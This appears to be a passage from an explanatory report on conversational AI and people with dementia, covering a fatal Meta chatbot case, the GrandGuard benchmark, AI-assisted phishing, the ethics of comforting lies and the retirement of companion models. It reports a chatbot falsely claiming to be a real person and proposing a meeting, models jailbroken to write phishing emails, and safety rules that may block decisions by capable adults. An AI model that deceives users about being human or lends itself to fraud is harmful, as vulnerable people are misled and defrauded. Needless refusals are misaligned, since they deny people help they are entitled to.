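Bue asked the right question, but he asked the chatbot, and its answer was false. Julie believes a different answer would probably have kept him from thinking a woman was waiting for him in New York.

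The people around him also tried hard to stop him. On 25 March, Linda reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in the city and asked whom he was visiting, but he brushed off her questions. She put Julie on the phone, took him on an errand to the hardware store and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they could not keep him at home but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8:45 pm he set off for the station with a suitcase. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University, injuring his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support.

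The family did not find the chat until the day after the fall. Linda had thought someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She could argue against the trip, but she could not tell him that his friend was a computer program, because she did not know herself.

Several of Meta's design choices contributed to this. The warning scrolled out of view while the check mark stayed visible. The chatbot flirted with a man who had called it his sister, and its messages appeared alongside those from his real friends. Meta's internal chatbot rules, more than 200 pages long, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Four months after Bue's death, the same character was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it allowed chatbots to claim to be real people.

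In this case, a widely available chatbot told a confused man that it was human and gave him an address, and he set out for it. The evidence that the chatbot prompted the trip is strong, because his family knew of no other reason for it. The link to his death is less direct, because he could have fallen on any walk in the dark.

One case can't show how often this happens, because reporters don't hear about confused people who ignored such messages or whose families stopped them in time. It also can't show how much his impairment mattered, because people without such impairments also travel to meet lovers who don't exist. His questions suggest he was partly able to defend himself, and honest answers from the chatbot might have been enough to protect him.

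### GrandGuard

Bue's death is one of the incidents that led Fan, Yang and colleagues to develop a safety test for chatbots that older people use (*GRANDGUARD*, 2026). They drew on 25 reports of AI-related harm, 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum about elder care and six earlier studies. They then listed 50 types of risk in five areas: mental well-being, money, medicine, privacy and "toxicity", which includes manipulation and sexual exploitation. They included only risks that are clearly greater for older people. For example, instructions for repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark are more dangerous for someone who falls easily.

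Ten models then responded to the same 500 risky prompts. A reply counted as safe only if it named the risk and avoided enabling the harm. The table's last column shows the result when a second model first checked the prompt and gave the chatbot private safety instructions.

| Model | Safe | Failed one criterion | Failed both | Safe with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 94.6% |
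| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 13.6% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 39.6% | 15.4% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.6% | 43.2% | 17.2% | 91.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 54.0% | 17.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 49.2% | 28.2% | 72.0% |

Most failing replies failed only one of the two criteria. For example, a reply that suggested a safer plan without mentioning the danger would fail, although it might do no harm. The share of replies that failed both criteria is a better measure of serious failures, and it was below 20% for every model except GPT-4.1 mini. All ten models date from 2025, and companies have since released newer ones.

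Fan and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each prompt was safe, without answering it. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 95.2% of the prompts unsafe, yet only 45.0% of its replies were safe. The researchers call this 50.2-point difference a "knowledge–action gap". The added instructions probably work by getting the model to use this knowledge when it replies. But all the prompts in this test were risky, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Part of the gap may therefore reflect excessive caution in judging prompts.

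The researchers also retrained Llama Guard 3, a program that screens messages for danger. The training raised the share of risky prompts it caught from 36% to 96%. They tested it on prompts produced in the same way as its training examples, so it would probably do worse on messages from real users.

For the added safety instructions, Fan and colleagues used a different program, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and wrote a policy for it to follow. Under the policy's rule for cognitive decline, if a prompt describes someone as confused or as having dementia, any request about making a financial, medical or legal decision is unsafe unless the person only wants information. This rule could have helped Bue with a question about money, since he said he was confused, but it can't help someone who doesn't mention their condition or doesn't know about it.

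The policy could also obstruct people who can decide for themselves. One of its examples of an unsafe request comes from an older person who wants to change their estate quickly in favour of a granddaughter, because she truly cares for them and their son does not. The widower's question about his will is very similar, but he may have been thinking about it for years. Fan and colleagues recognise this risk to autonomy and advise developers to treat age as one cue among several.

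A model wrote most of GrandGuard's prompts, and each was a single message. No older person talked with a chatbot in the test. GrandGuard therefore measures how models respond to an obvious sign of risk in one message, whereas Bue's conversation became dangerous gradually.

### When other people use AI to deceive

Criminals and relatives can also use a chatbot to deceive someone who has never used one. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters reporters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from two groups in California. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or revealing private information. The links in this test were harmless and led to a page explaining the study.

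Twelve of the older volunteers, or 11%, clicked on a link in a test email. With so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 18%. For comparison, employees fell for 5.8% of the test emails in campaigns run by clients of the security firm Proofpoint, according to the Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025). But that rate is per email, while the 11% is per person, and most volunteers received more than one email. Per email, the volunteers' rate was 4.5% (12 of 268), so the test does not show that they were easier to fool than office workers.

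The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful, but the reporters had picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen. The study had no emails written by people for comparison, and clicking on a link is only the first step towards losing money. The researchers did not report anyone's cognitive status. One volunteer, a retired doctor of 85, clicked on a link about discounts for older people that he didn't need, and could not explain why.

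The larger danger may come after the first reply. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions. Heiding and Lermen warn that models can keep up such conversations for weeks and build trust before anyone asks for money. A criminal with a record of every conversation could refer to promises that a victim with dementia never made. If the victim became suspicious, the criminal could wait for them to forget the reason.

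People don't always end a relationship with a chatbot when they know it doesn't love them. Think Global Health quotes a romance-scam victim who already knew what a warning would explain. The victim said of the chatbot, "I know she [the bot] doesn't really love me", but added that it wrote every morning, while the victim's own children didn't call even once a month.

A relative who uses AI to manipulate someone may be harder to detect than a stranger who does. GrandGuard's examples include a request to persuade an elderly father to transfer his savings quickly, before he changes his mind. A son who knows his father's fears could ask a chatbot for ten versions of such a message and choose the best. There is no good evidence on how often this happens. Fraud was already rising before chatbots became common. Leguizamon and colleagues report that the share of older Americans who said they had been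 victims in the previous five years grew from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Trials of conversational AI in dementia

Researchers have mostly studied conversational AI as a way to help people with dementia. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and their carers. Twenty-four of the studies used social robots, and only eight used large language models or similar systems. The studies had between 4 and 274 participants, and 26 had fewer than 30.

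Some of the results are encouraging. In a Korean trial with 66 people, those who used the social robot PIO gained 3.9 points on a 30-point test of cognition, while the others hardly changed. Among 80 people who received regular automated telephone calls, memory improved and depression fell. In the largest trial, an automated programme reduced depression and strain, but the 274 participants were carers.

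These benefits are uncertain. Only eight of the studies randomly assigned people to groups, and Chan and colleagues rated no outcome in those eight as having a low risk of bias. They found no trial large enough to reliably compare a language model with usual care.

Language models clearly keep people talking. When researchers added GPT-3.5 to a system for ten residents in long-term care, the average session grew from under 3 minutes to nearly 54, and six residents asked for more. For a lonely person, this may be a pleasure and a benefit in itself. It also gives a system far more time to influence someone, and we can't tell from the length of a conversation whether that influence is good.

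The review covered cognition, mood and social life, carers' wellbeing, and how well people accepted the systems, but it did not include manipulation as an outcome. Chan and colleagues name over-trust and dependence as risks that researchers still need to study.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* (Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of MindTalker, a companion based on GPT-4, with eight people who had early dementia. Over about a month, the participants enjoyed its novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and they stressed that it could not replace people. Omidi and colleagues warn that people with dementia are less able to evaluate what a model tells them. They also cite a test in which speech-recognition software got about 21% of words wrong for people with dementia, compared with about 8% for people with normal cognition.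 A voice assistant may therefore mishear someone with dementia and give a sensible answer to a different question.

Perhaps few people with dementia use chatbots on purpose so far. Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi, in *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, surveyed 286 older people in Britain, 92 of whom had mild cognitive impairment or early dementia. Only 14% of all respondents used generative AI, partly because the others mistrusted it or knew little about it. More than half of the non-users were willing to try it. Such surveys can miss people like Bue, who might have said he had never used a chatbot.

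### What nobody has tested

Researchers have shown that chatbots can change the choices of healthy adults and, with some exceptions, that people with weaker cognition respond to scams in riskier ways. This suggests that many people with dementia could be easier for a chatbot to influence than other people, at least while they can still use it and act on its advice. But nobody appears to have tested this directly, and the scam research gives reason to expect the effect to vary with the stage of the disease and how much help a person has.

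Researchers could test whether people with dementia notice a chatbot's manipulation without putting anyone's savings at risk. With the consent of participants and their families, a chatbot could recommend one of two films over several days, sometimes contradicting what it had said before or mentioning an agreement that was never made. Researchers could then see who noticed, at what stage of impairment, and whether a written summary of the previous conversation helped. If it did, much of the problem would lie in memory, and developers could reduce it by keeping the summary on the screen. If people read the summary and still trusted the chatbot, they would need help judging motives, which is much harder for software to provide.

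## Whether it is right to deceive people with dementia for their comfort

Someone who can no longer judge other people's motives depends on those motives being good. Well-meaning family carers and nurses sometimes tell people with dementia comforting untruths, and software could do the same. Suppose Ruth, who has Alzheimer's disease, lives with a daughter who is out at work all day. Ruth's husband, Tom, died four years ago. Most afternoons, Ruth asks the voice assistant in her kitchen when Tom will be home. What should it answer?

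### What carers do

Alzheimer's Society's *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?* lists questions that carers may recognise, including one about when a long-dead father is coming to visit. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* reports that earlier studies found that more than 90% of carers occasionally lie to the people they look after.

*What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2022) reports on a British inquiry whose panel included people with dementia, carers and professionals. The panel arranged carers' responses in five steps from truth to lie. The replies to Ruth here are invented.

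| Step | A possible reply to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Telling the whole truth | "I'm sorry, Ruth. Tom died four years ago." |
| Looking for another meaning | "You're missing him. What did you two do in the evenings?" |
| Distracting | "Shall we put some music on?" |
| Going along with it | "You'll want his supper ready, then." |
| Lying | "He rang. He'll be home at six." |

A person with dementia who asks for someone who has died may really need comfort or closeness, so it makes sense for carers to look for another meaning in the request. The panel advised carers to start as near the whole truth as they can and move away from it only if the truth would cause unnecessary distress. It accepted outright lies only in extreme circumstances, to prevent harm.

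Everyday practice is looser. For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), the lead researcher worked as a nurse on two dementia wards in England and recorded 250 untruths by 63 staff. Outright lies were the most common kind, and none were part of a care plan. When one patient kept calling for their mother, a healthcare assistant warmly told them she was at home and fine, and the patient stopped asking.

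Murray and colleagues concluded that the effect depended less on the words than on whether staff showed empathy and wanted to meet the patient's needs. In one case, two nurses told an agitated man that the doctor insisted he take his tablets, and one added that she had taken hers, but he took none. The conclusion is plausible, but the same observer judged both the staff's motives and the patients' reactions, so they could have seen more kindness in conversations that went well.

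A lie can also force other people to keep it up. *Care That Matters* describes a nursing home resident who asked where her husband was. Staff told her that he was at the cottage with the couple's son, although her husband had died years before. Staff said they felt forced to lie when relatives had hidden the truth.

### The argument against

Sparrow and Sparrow, two critics of care robots, think that such deception is wrong even when it comforts. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, summarises their argument. Applied to Ruth and the promise that Tom will be home at six, it runs roughly as follows:

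1. The promise gives Ruth a false belief or strengthens one she already has.
2. Ruth wants Tom to come home. The promise can only make her feel that he will.
3. An illusion is therefore unlikely to give her what she wants or serve her interests, so her comfort is not a real benefit.
4. People have a duty to see the world as it is, and the promise makes this harder for her.
5. Anyone who deceives Ruth treats her as an object to be managed and fails to respect her as a person, even if they mean well.

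Tamir does not state the second premise, but the argument depends on something like it. If the first three premises are true, there is no benefit to weigh against the lie. The last two would make the lie wrong even if it had a benefit.

Sharkey and Sharkey put more weight on consequences. They worry that people will overestimate a robot's understanding and trust its decisions, or be hurt when they discover that their companion is a machine. According to Tamir, they accept some well-meant deception if it leaves the person better off. They could therefore object to Ruth relying on the assistant without objecting to every comforting reply.

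### Four replies

If Ruth fears that Tom has had an accident, hearing that he is safe ends the fear, and her relief is as real as it would be if he were alive. So the third premise is too strong as it stands, but it holds for other goods. A false promise can't give her Tom's company, and a chatbot that tells her it loves her can't give her a husband's love. *Robots Like Me* argues that human carers don't always truly care either, and that it may be enough for a robot to behave as if it cared. That seems right for a gentle tone of voice, but much less so for a declaration of love.

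Pretence also need not deceive anyone. On one of the wards, a patient waved goodbye to everyone, a nurse answered "See you later alligator", and the patient laughed. Someone can likewise enjoy a robot pet such as PARO, a seal developed in Japan for hospitals and nursing homes, while knowing that it is a machine. In that case the first premise is false, but it can be hard to tell what the person believes. Professionals interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* feared that a robot shaped like an animal could mislead people with dementia even if nobody called it real. Care staff in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* often talked to residents as if the robots were alive, and cared more about residents' wellbeing than about deception.

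The truth may also hurt someone afresh each time they hear it. *Telling a ‘good or white lie’* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes a carer who told their mother that her husband was dead and watched her go through the whole process of grieving. The next time she asked, the carer went along with her. If Ruth asks every afternoon and has always forgotten the answer by the next day, telling her the truth could make her grieve every day and leave her no better informed. This greatly weakens the fourth premise.

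But another carer in the same study said their mother now accepts such news calmly and says she must have forgotten. The British panel therefore advised carers to try the truth again later, even if it once caused distress. Casey and colleagues add that a person who has no chance to grieve may become fixated on the death, and that carers may lie partly to relieve their own stress.

Finally, Ruth's earlier wishes can guide her carers. If she wrote while she was well that she would rather be comforted than corrected, carers who tell her a kind untruth are respecting her decision, which answers much of the fifth premise. Kirtley and Williamson recommend such advance statements but warn that people's opinions can change substantially. Suppose Ruth wrote at 70 that she always wanted the truth, and at 85 she sobs whenever she hears it. Her statement is a good reason to try the truth first, but it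 doesn't seem to justify repeating the truth every afternoon, since she could hardly have known at 70 what that would be like.

These replies justify some lies, but answering Ruth's question seldom requires one. The assistant can say that she must be missing Tom and ask about him, which comforts her without asserting anything false. Comforting her honestly is harder if she asks outright whether he is dead, because changing the subject could mislead her as much as a lie would. In that case, the assistant should probably call her daughter.

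### When the speaker is a product

One clear advantage of the assistant over a tired carer is that it could answer Ruth's fortieth question as gently as her first. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* that a companion robot could spare people with dementia the impatience they meet from others when they repeat themselves.

However, an AI system would lack some of the limits on a carer's lies. Carers often feel guilty about lying, which gives them a reason to stop and reconsider. A company could program a comforting lie once and have it repeated to thousands of people without anyone reconsidering it. Ruth could also infer less from the system's tone. Patients on the wards often responded badly when staff were brusque or were serving their own needs, but a synthetic voice can sound equally warm whatever the company wants from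 her.

The carers whom Casey and colleagues interviewed thought that only someone who knows the person well should tell them a white lie. A voice assistant may have years of records about Ruth but still lack information about what is happening in her house. Kirtley and Williamson warn against assuming that a strange belief is false because the speaker has dementia. They describe a woman who believed that men in her loft were putting worms in her veins. Workmen had in fact spent a long time repairing her ceiling after a flood. If Ruth reports a man in the loft, an assistant that soothes her by agreeing with everything she says may miss a burglar.

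Its records could still be useful. The panel wanted carers to write down what works and respond consistently, so a log that Ruth's daughter could read would be better than unplanned lies. But the same log might show a company that promising Tom's return keeps Ruth talking, or that she agrees to things when she thinks Tom wants them. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans, 2026) warns that families, clinicians, insurers and companies may share such data without transparent oversight, and calls for safeguards to stop commercial incentives from overriding patients' welfare.

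A nurse who tells Ruth that Tom is on his way is partly excused because the nurse is trying to help and gains little from the lie. This excuse is weaker for a company that earns more the longer Ruth talks. Guidelines for paid carers by Ian James and colleagues, reproduced in FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying*, allow lies only in the person's best interests. They also require an assessment of the person's mental capacity beforehand and communication with the family. Nobody assesses Ruth's capacity when her daughter buys a voice assistant in a shop.

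*How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* argues that using human-like robots to deceive people would hardly be justified, because more help from professional carers would be better. This is convincing where that help exists. While Ruth's daughter is at work, the alternative may be that Ruth is alone. But Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues point out that adopting such devices can make lower staffing seem acceptable, so a convincing companion could be one reason she is left without a carer.

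### Answering in Tom's voice

Amazon has demonstrated a feature that lets its assistant Alexa imitate a person's voice from recordings, including the voice of someone who has died. An assistant with this feature could tell Ruth in Tom's voice that he will be home at six.

This goes well beyond a nurse's white lie, because hearing Tom would give Ruth new evidence that he is alive. She would also be wrong about who was speaking, and anyone who controlled the voice could use her trust in Tom to influence her. Kirtley and Williamson's panel opposed what it called environmental lies, such as a painted shop front in a care home, but did not oppose a small real shop. A simulated Tom resembles the painted shop front because it is a lasting illusion rather than a reply to one moment of distress.

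*Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* describes three mistakes about such machines. People may misunderstand who or what is operating the machine, believe that its feelings are real, or take a robot animal for a live one. A simulated Tom would encourage the first two mistakes. Believing that a machine has feelings can cause new worries. For example, some older people may fear that their robot will forget them while they are away from home.

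*Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 67 people in Switzerland about care technology, including a robot called Pepper. Twenty-seven were older people, with an average age of 87, and the rest were family or professional carers. The idea of giving Pepper a relative's voice disturbed people in all three groups. One older person said, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." But a professional carer whose own mother had dementia recalled a day when her mother was raging and she could not leave work. She said she would have been glad to send a Pepper that spoke in her own voice.

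Her case is easier to defend than Tom's because she is alive, would have agreed to the imitation, and wanted it for an emergency. The imitation would still have deceived her mother, and a phone call might have calmed her mother without deceiving her.

### What older people say they want

In the best available survey, by Berridge and colleagues, 69% of respondents, who were aged 25 to 88, felt uncomfortable with being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. A blog post, *AI Robots are Coming for your Children* (2026), misreports this as 69% of older adults.

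The researchers surveyed 825 members of an online research group in Oregon in June 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. They asked people to imagine having dementia and to say how comfortable they would be if their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was human.

| Answer | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 35.7% | 48.9% | 43.6% |
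| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28.0% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.5% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 11.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Among people aged 65 and over, 73% were uncomfortable, so the blog post slightly understates older people's objections. About a quarter of participants reported memory problems, and their answers did not clearly differ from the others'. But no participants had dementia, about 95% were white, and most had a degree. Sixteen people commented that they would not have an opinion or would not care if they had dementia.

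People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots*, younger adults answered an open question about their ethical concerns, and only 20 of 67 raised any. Deception and less human contact came up most often. People may object to deception when a survey describes it but not think of it themselves.

News reports of a 2026 study from Singapore appear to support the finding from Oregon. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar. Participants who found it more human-like were less inclined to use such a chatbot in daily life.

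The Asia Research News headline, *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, claims more than the study shows. Everyone used the same chatbot, so nobody chose between one that pretended to be human and one that didn't. According to the article, the researchers found a link between seeing Ami Chat as more human and wanting it less only after they accounted for how close the conversation felt, which means the link holds among people who felt equally close to it. The study measured first impressions after one session. People who had trouble concentrating or were less satisfied with their lives were keener to use the chatbot, so those most at risk of confusion may also be the most willing users.

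People with dementia have said more about carers' lies than about machines. Day, James and colleagues interviewed people with dementia, who considered lies acceptable if they were in the person's best interest. Their judgement also depended on the carer's motive and on whether the person would know about the lie. In Casey and colleagues' focus groups, most of the 14 people with memory problems accepted a small lie to prevent distress, though some feared it would damage trust. Participants generally wanted to be told the truth while they were still aware of their condition, and accepted lies mainly for people in later stages. Casey and colleagues suggest that participants may have been distancing themselves from a future they feared.

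People can consistently accept a nurse's white lie about Tom's death and reject a machine that passes for a person. The nurse's lie misleads Ruth about one fact, but if she believes a machine is a person, she will misjudge the motives behind everything it tells her, as Thongbue Wongbandue did when a chatbot assured him that it was real. The case for letting the assistant avoid the subject of Tom's death is therefore much stronger than the case for letting it claim to be human.

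However, nearly a third of the people asked in Oregon said they would be comfortable with that claim, and some may mean it. Doctors could ask soon after a diagnosis, while the person can still explain which untruths they would accept and from whom.

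## When a system people rely on fails or disappears

An assistant that never lies to Ruth can still fail her. It may give her wrong advice about her medication, or its maker may change it or switch it off. Even a computer she has never used can harm her if the office that pays her pension believes its figures over her word.

### After a visible mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an automated adviser after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. For example, a driver may stop using a satnav after it causes a 20-minute delay, but few people give up on their own judgment after choosing a slow road. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this tendency in five experiments with 2,367 people, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015).

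In one of them, 361 mostly young adults played admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how well former students had done compared with their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to first see 15 of the model's predictions with the right answers, make 15 predictions of their own, do both or do neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for predicting how ten more students had done would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

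Choosing the model paid more, an average of $1.78 against $1.38. Yet people who had seen it make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them.

The other experiments changed the payments, the task or the human adviser. The table shows the average errors seen by people who could compare both sets of predictions. The last column gives φ, which measures how strongly seeing both sets was associated with rejecting the model, from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect association). It equals √(χ²/N), where χ² is the published test statistic and N is the number of people compared.

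| Task and choice | People | Human error | Model error | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: own predictions or the model's | 361 | 26.7 | 23.1 | 0.38 |
| The same, with three payment schemes | 206 | 29.1 | 22.6 | no comparison group |
| Air passengers by state: own or the model's | 410 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 0.12 |
| The same, repeated | 1,036 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.15 |
| Students: another person's or the model's | 354 | 26.7 | 23.1 | 0.23 |

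The aversion was weakest in the air passenger task, where the model made about half as much error as people did. A large enough advantage might remove the aversion altogether. Dietvorst and colleagues tested 1,036 people, partly because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and found the effect again.

People also judged the model's mistakes differently from their own. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among those who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Those who were equally confident in both usually chose the human.

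People may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. This would explain why people in the first experiment who had not yet seen the model's predictions were more confident in it than in themselves. It would also explain the six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation*, which seem to contradict the earlier finding because people in them followed algorithms more readily than they followed other people.

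*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) offers a rival explanation, a mathematical model in which workers overrule an algorithm more accurate than they are in order to appear skilled. This might explain some decisions by judges or doctors, but not why a retired man at home would abandon a chatbot, since he has no employer to impress.

Algorithm aversion is also hard to reconcile with the behavior of people who followed a robot after watching it drive in circles. One difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every prediction and had another forecaster to turn to. In the smoke-filled corridor, people had little time and no obvious second guide. People probably become averse to a system only if they notice its error, remember it, and have an alternative. Someone with dementia may not meet any of these conditions.

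*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a review in which older people tended to be more averse to algorithms, though we might have expected over-trust.

### Winning back trust

In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people were more willing to use imperfect algorithms if they could adjust the forecasts, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes this to people's sense that they can correct the system's errors. That sense could mislead a patient who can't tell in which direction an answer is wrong.

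An apology from a chatbot should restore very little trust. Apologies between people restore trust partly because the speaker gives something up and commits to doing better. A chatbot can apologise whenever a user complains, even if nothing will change, and may do so when its original answer was right. If an apology is equally likely whether or not somebody has fixed the fault, it is no evidence that the fault is gone.

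An explanation can do more to restore trust if it shows which answers the problem affected. Suppose the widower learns that his chatbot used last year's tax thresholds and that the company has now updated them. He has a reason to recheck its old tax answers, but not to distrust its recipes. Even a good explanation only justifies trying the chatbot again, and any further trust has to depend on whether its later answers are right. Someone who can't check or remember those answers has no sound way to rebuild trust, although their feelings towards the chatbot may recover quickly.

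### Using a system without trusting it

Some people keep using a system after they stop trusting it, and this can be reasonable. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer, c the harm of a wrong one and a the value of the best alternative. It is worth continuing as long as

p·b − (1 − p)·c > a

Suppose b is 1 and c is 2, and two people both lower their estimate of p from 0.9 to 0.75 after a few mistakes. The chatbot's value to each of them falls from 0.7 to 0.25. The man whose daughter can answer his questions (a = 0.5) should now ask her instead. The housebound woman has nobody else to ask (a = 0), so she should keep using the chatbot.

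Continued use is therefore poor evidence of trust. A company that looks only at how often people return would see that the man had lost confidence in its system but miss that the woman had too. Emotional dependence can also keep people using a system they no longer trust. Someone may stop believing an AI companion's advice and still want its company in the evening.

### Replika in February 2023

The company behind Replika advertises its chatbot as "The AI companion who cares". On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning them, and chatbots that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

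*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts with phrases that suggested mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) in the 33 days before the change to 63 (0.65%) in the 26 days from that date. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention lines. Negativity did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the change very probably caused most of the increase.

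The posts can't show how many users became ill. People in distress may post more, and a phrase such as "I feel alone" is not a diagnosis. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, though 32 of those blamed the change in Replika.

To isolate the cause, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Expected mourning averaged 8 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it became cold and rejected them. The average was 39 if it rejected them but the company let them go back to the old version. Replika's owner had offered existing users this option in March 2023, about seven weeks after the change. In the study, the option reduced expected mourning by less than a quarter, perhaps because users would still have experienced the rejection.

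People may also mourn a companion after an update that improves it. In another imagined update, the companion became able to love more than 600 other users at once. People agreed that it was technically better, but the mourning they expected to feel averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change. All these figures are predictions about an imaginary loss, and people may misjudge how they would feel.

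Replika users had also rated their companion above a close friend for closeness and support, though below a close family member. Most of the 101 participants in that survey were paying subscribers, so the results describe devoted users rather than typical ones.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers.

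In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence, for instance in creative work. One person had named their chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another was sorry not to have said goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart".

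Many people also objected to having no say. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but grief was not significantly more common in them. Just over half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" mentioned rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how committed protesters felt rather than how most users felt.

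*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. This seems too simple, because a writer who has spent a year learning how to get good drafts from one model loses working knowledge when that model is withdrawn, even if its successor scores higher on every test.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. This small group may include many of those who would find the loss hardest, since people who kept choosing an old model were probably the most attached to it.

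OpenAI also said that complaints about the first removal had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had moved to GPT-5.1 when GPT-4o disappeared lost it 26 days later.

Some users tried to take their companion elsewhere. Lai had found few plans to do this in August 2025, perhaps because people thought of GPT-4o as inseparable from ChatGPT. Before the final retirement, however, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to build substitutes. Building one takes some technical skill, so it is a poor option for someone who is ill or confused.

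There is a serious argument for withdrawing GPT-4o. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), eight lawsuits alleged that the model's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the lawsuits. If the allegations are true, the warmth that some people mourned endangered others, and keeping the model available would have prolonged the risk.

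### Moxie

Moxie was a robot about a foot tall, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy about eight years old. Its maker, Embodied, sold it to help children, particularly those with special needs, practise social skills. In late 2024 the company failed to raise the money it needed and announced that it would close. Because the robots depended on the company's servers, they would stop talking. Most buyers would get no refund, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug*.

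Parents posted videos of children sobbing and begging someone to save their friend. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes an exchange in which Moxie thanked an adult user for their friendship and asked for a favourite memory before they parted. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure. It also released OpenMoxie, software meant to keep the robots working, but families needed technical skill to use it and got little notice or support.

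In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed four of these videos to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's distress. They most often named the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. Participants were almost evenly divided on whether the service should have to continue. Supporters wanted robots that could do something useful without a server, while opponents pointed to the costs and the danger of encouraging unhealthy attachment.

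The study did not include the affected children, so it could not measure how long their grief lasted. The researchers also chose videos of distress, which excluded children who were not upset.

### Older people who lose a robot

Evidence on older people is much more limited. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when 20 telepresence robots were placed in five Canadian care homes and later removed. Relatives controlled the robots remotely to make video calls and move around with a resident. Eighteen residents with dementia took part in the research.

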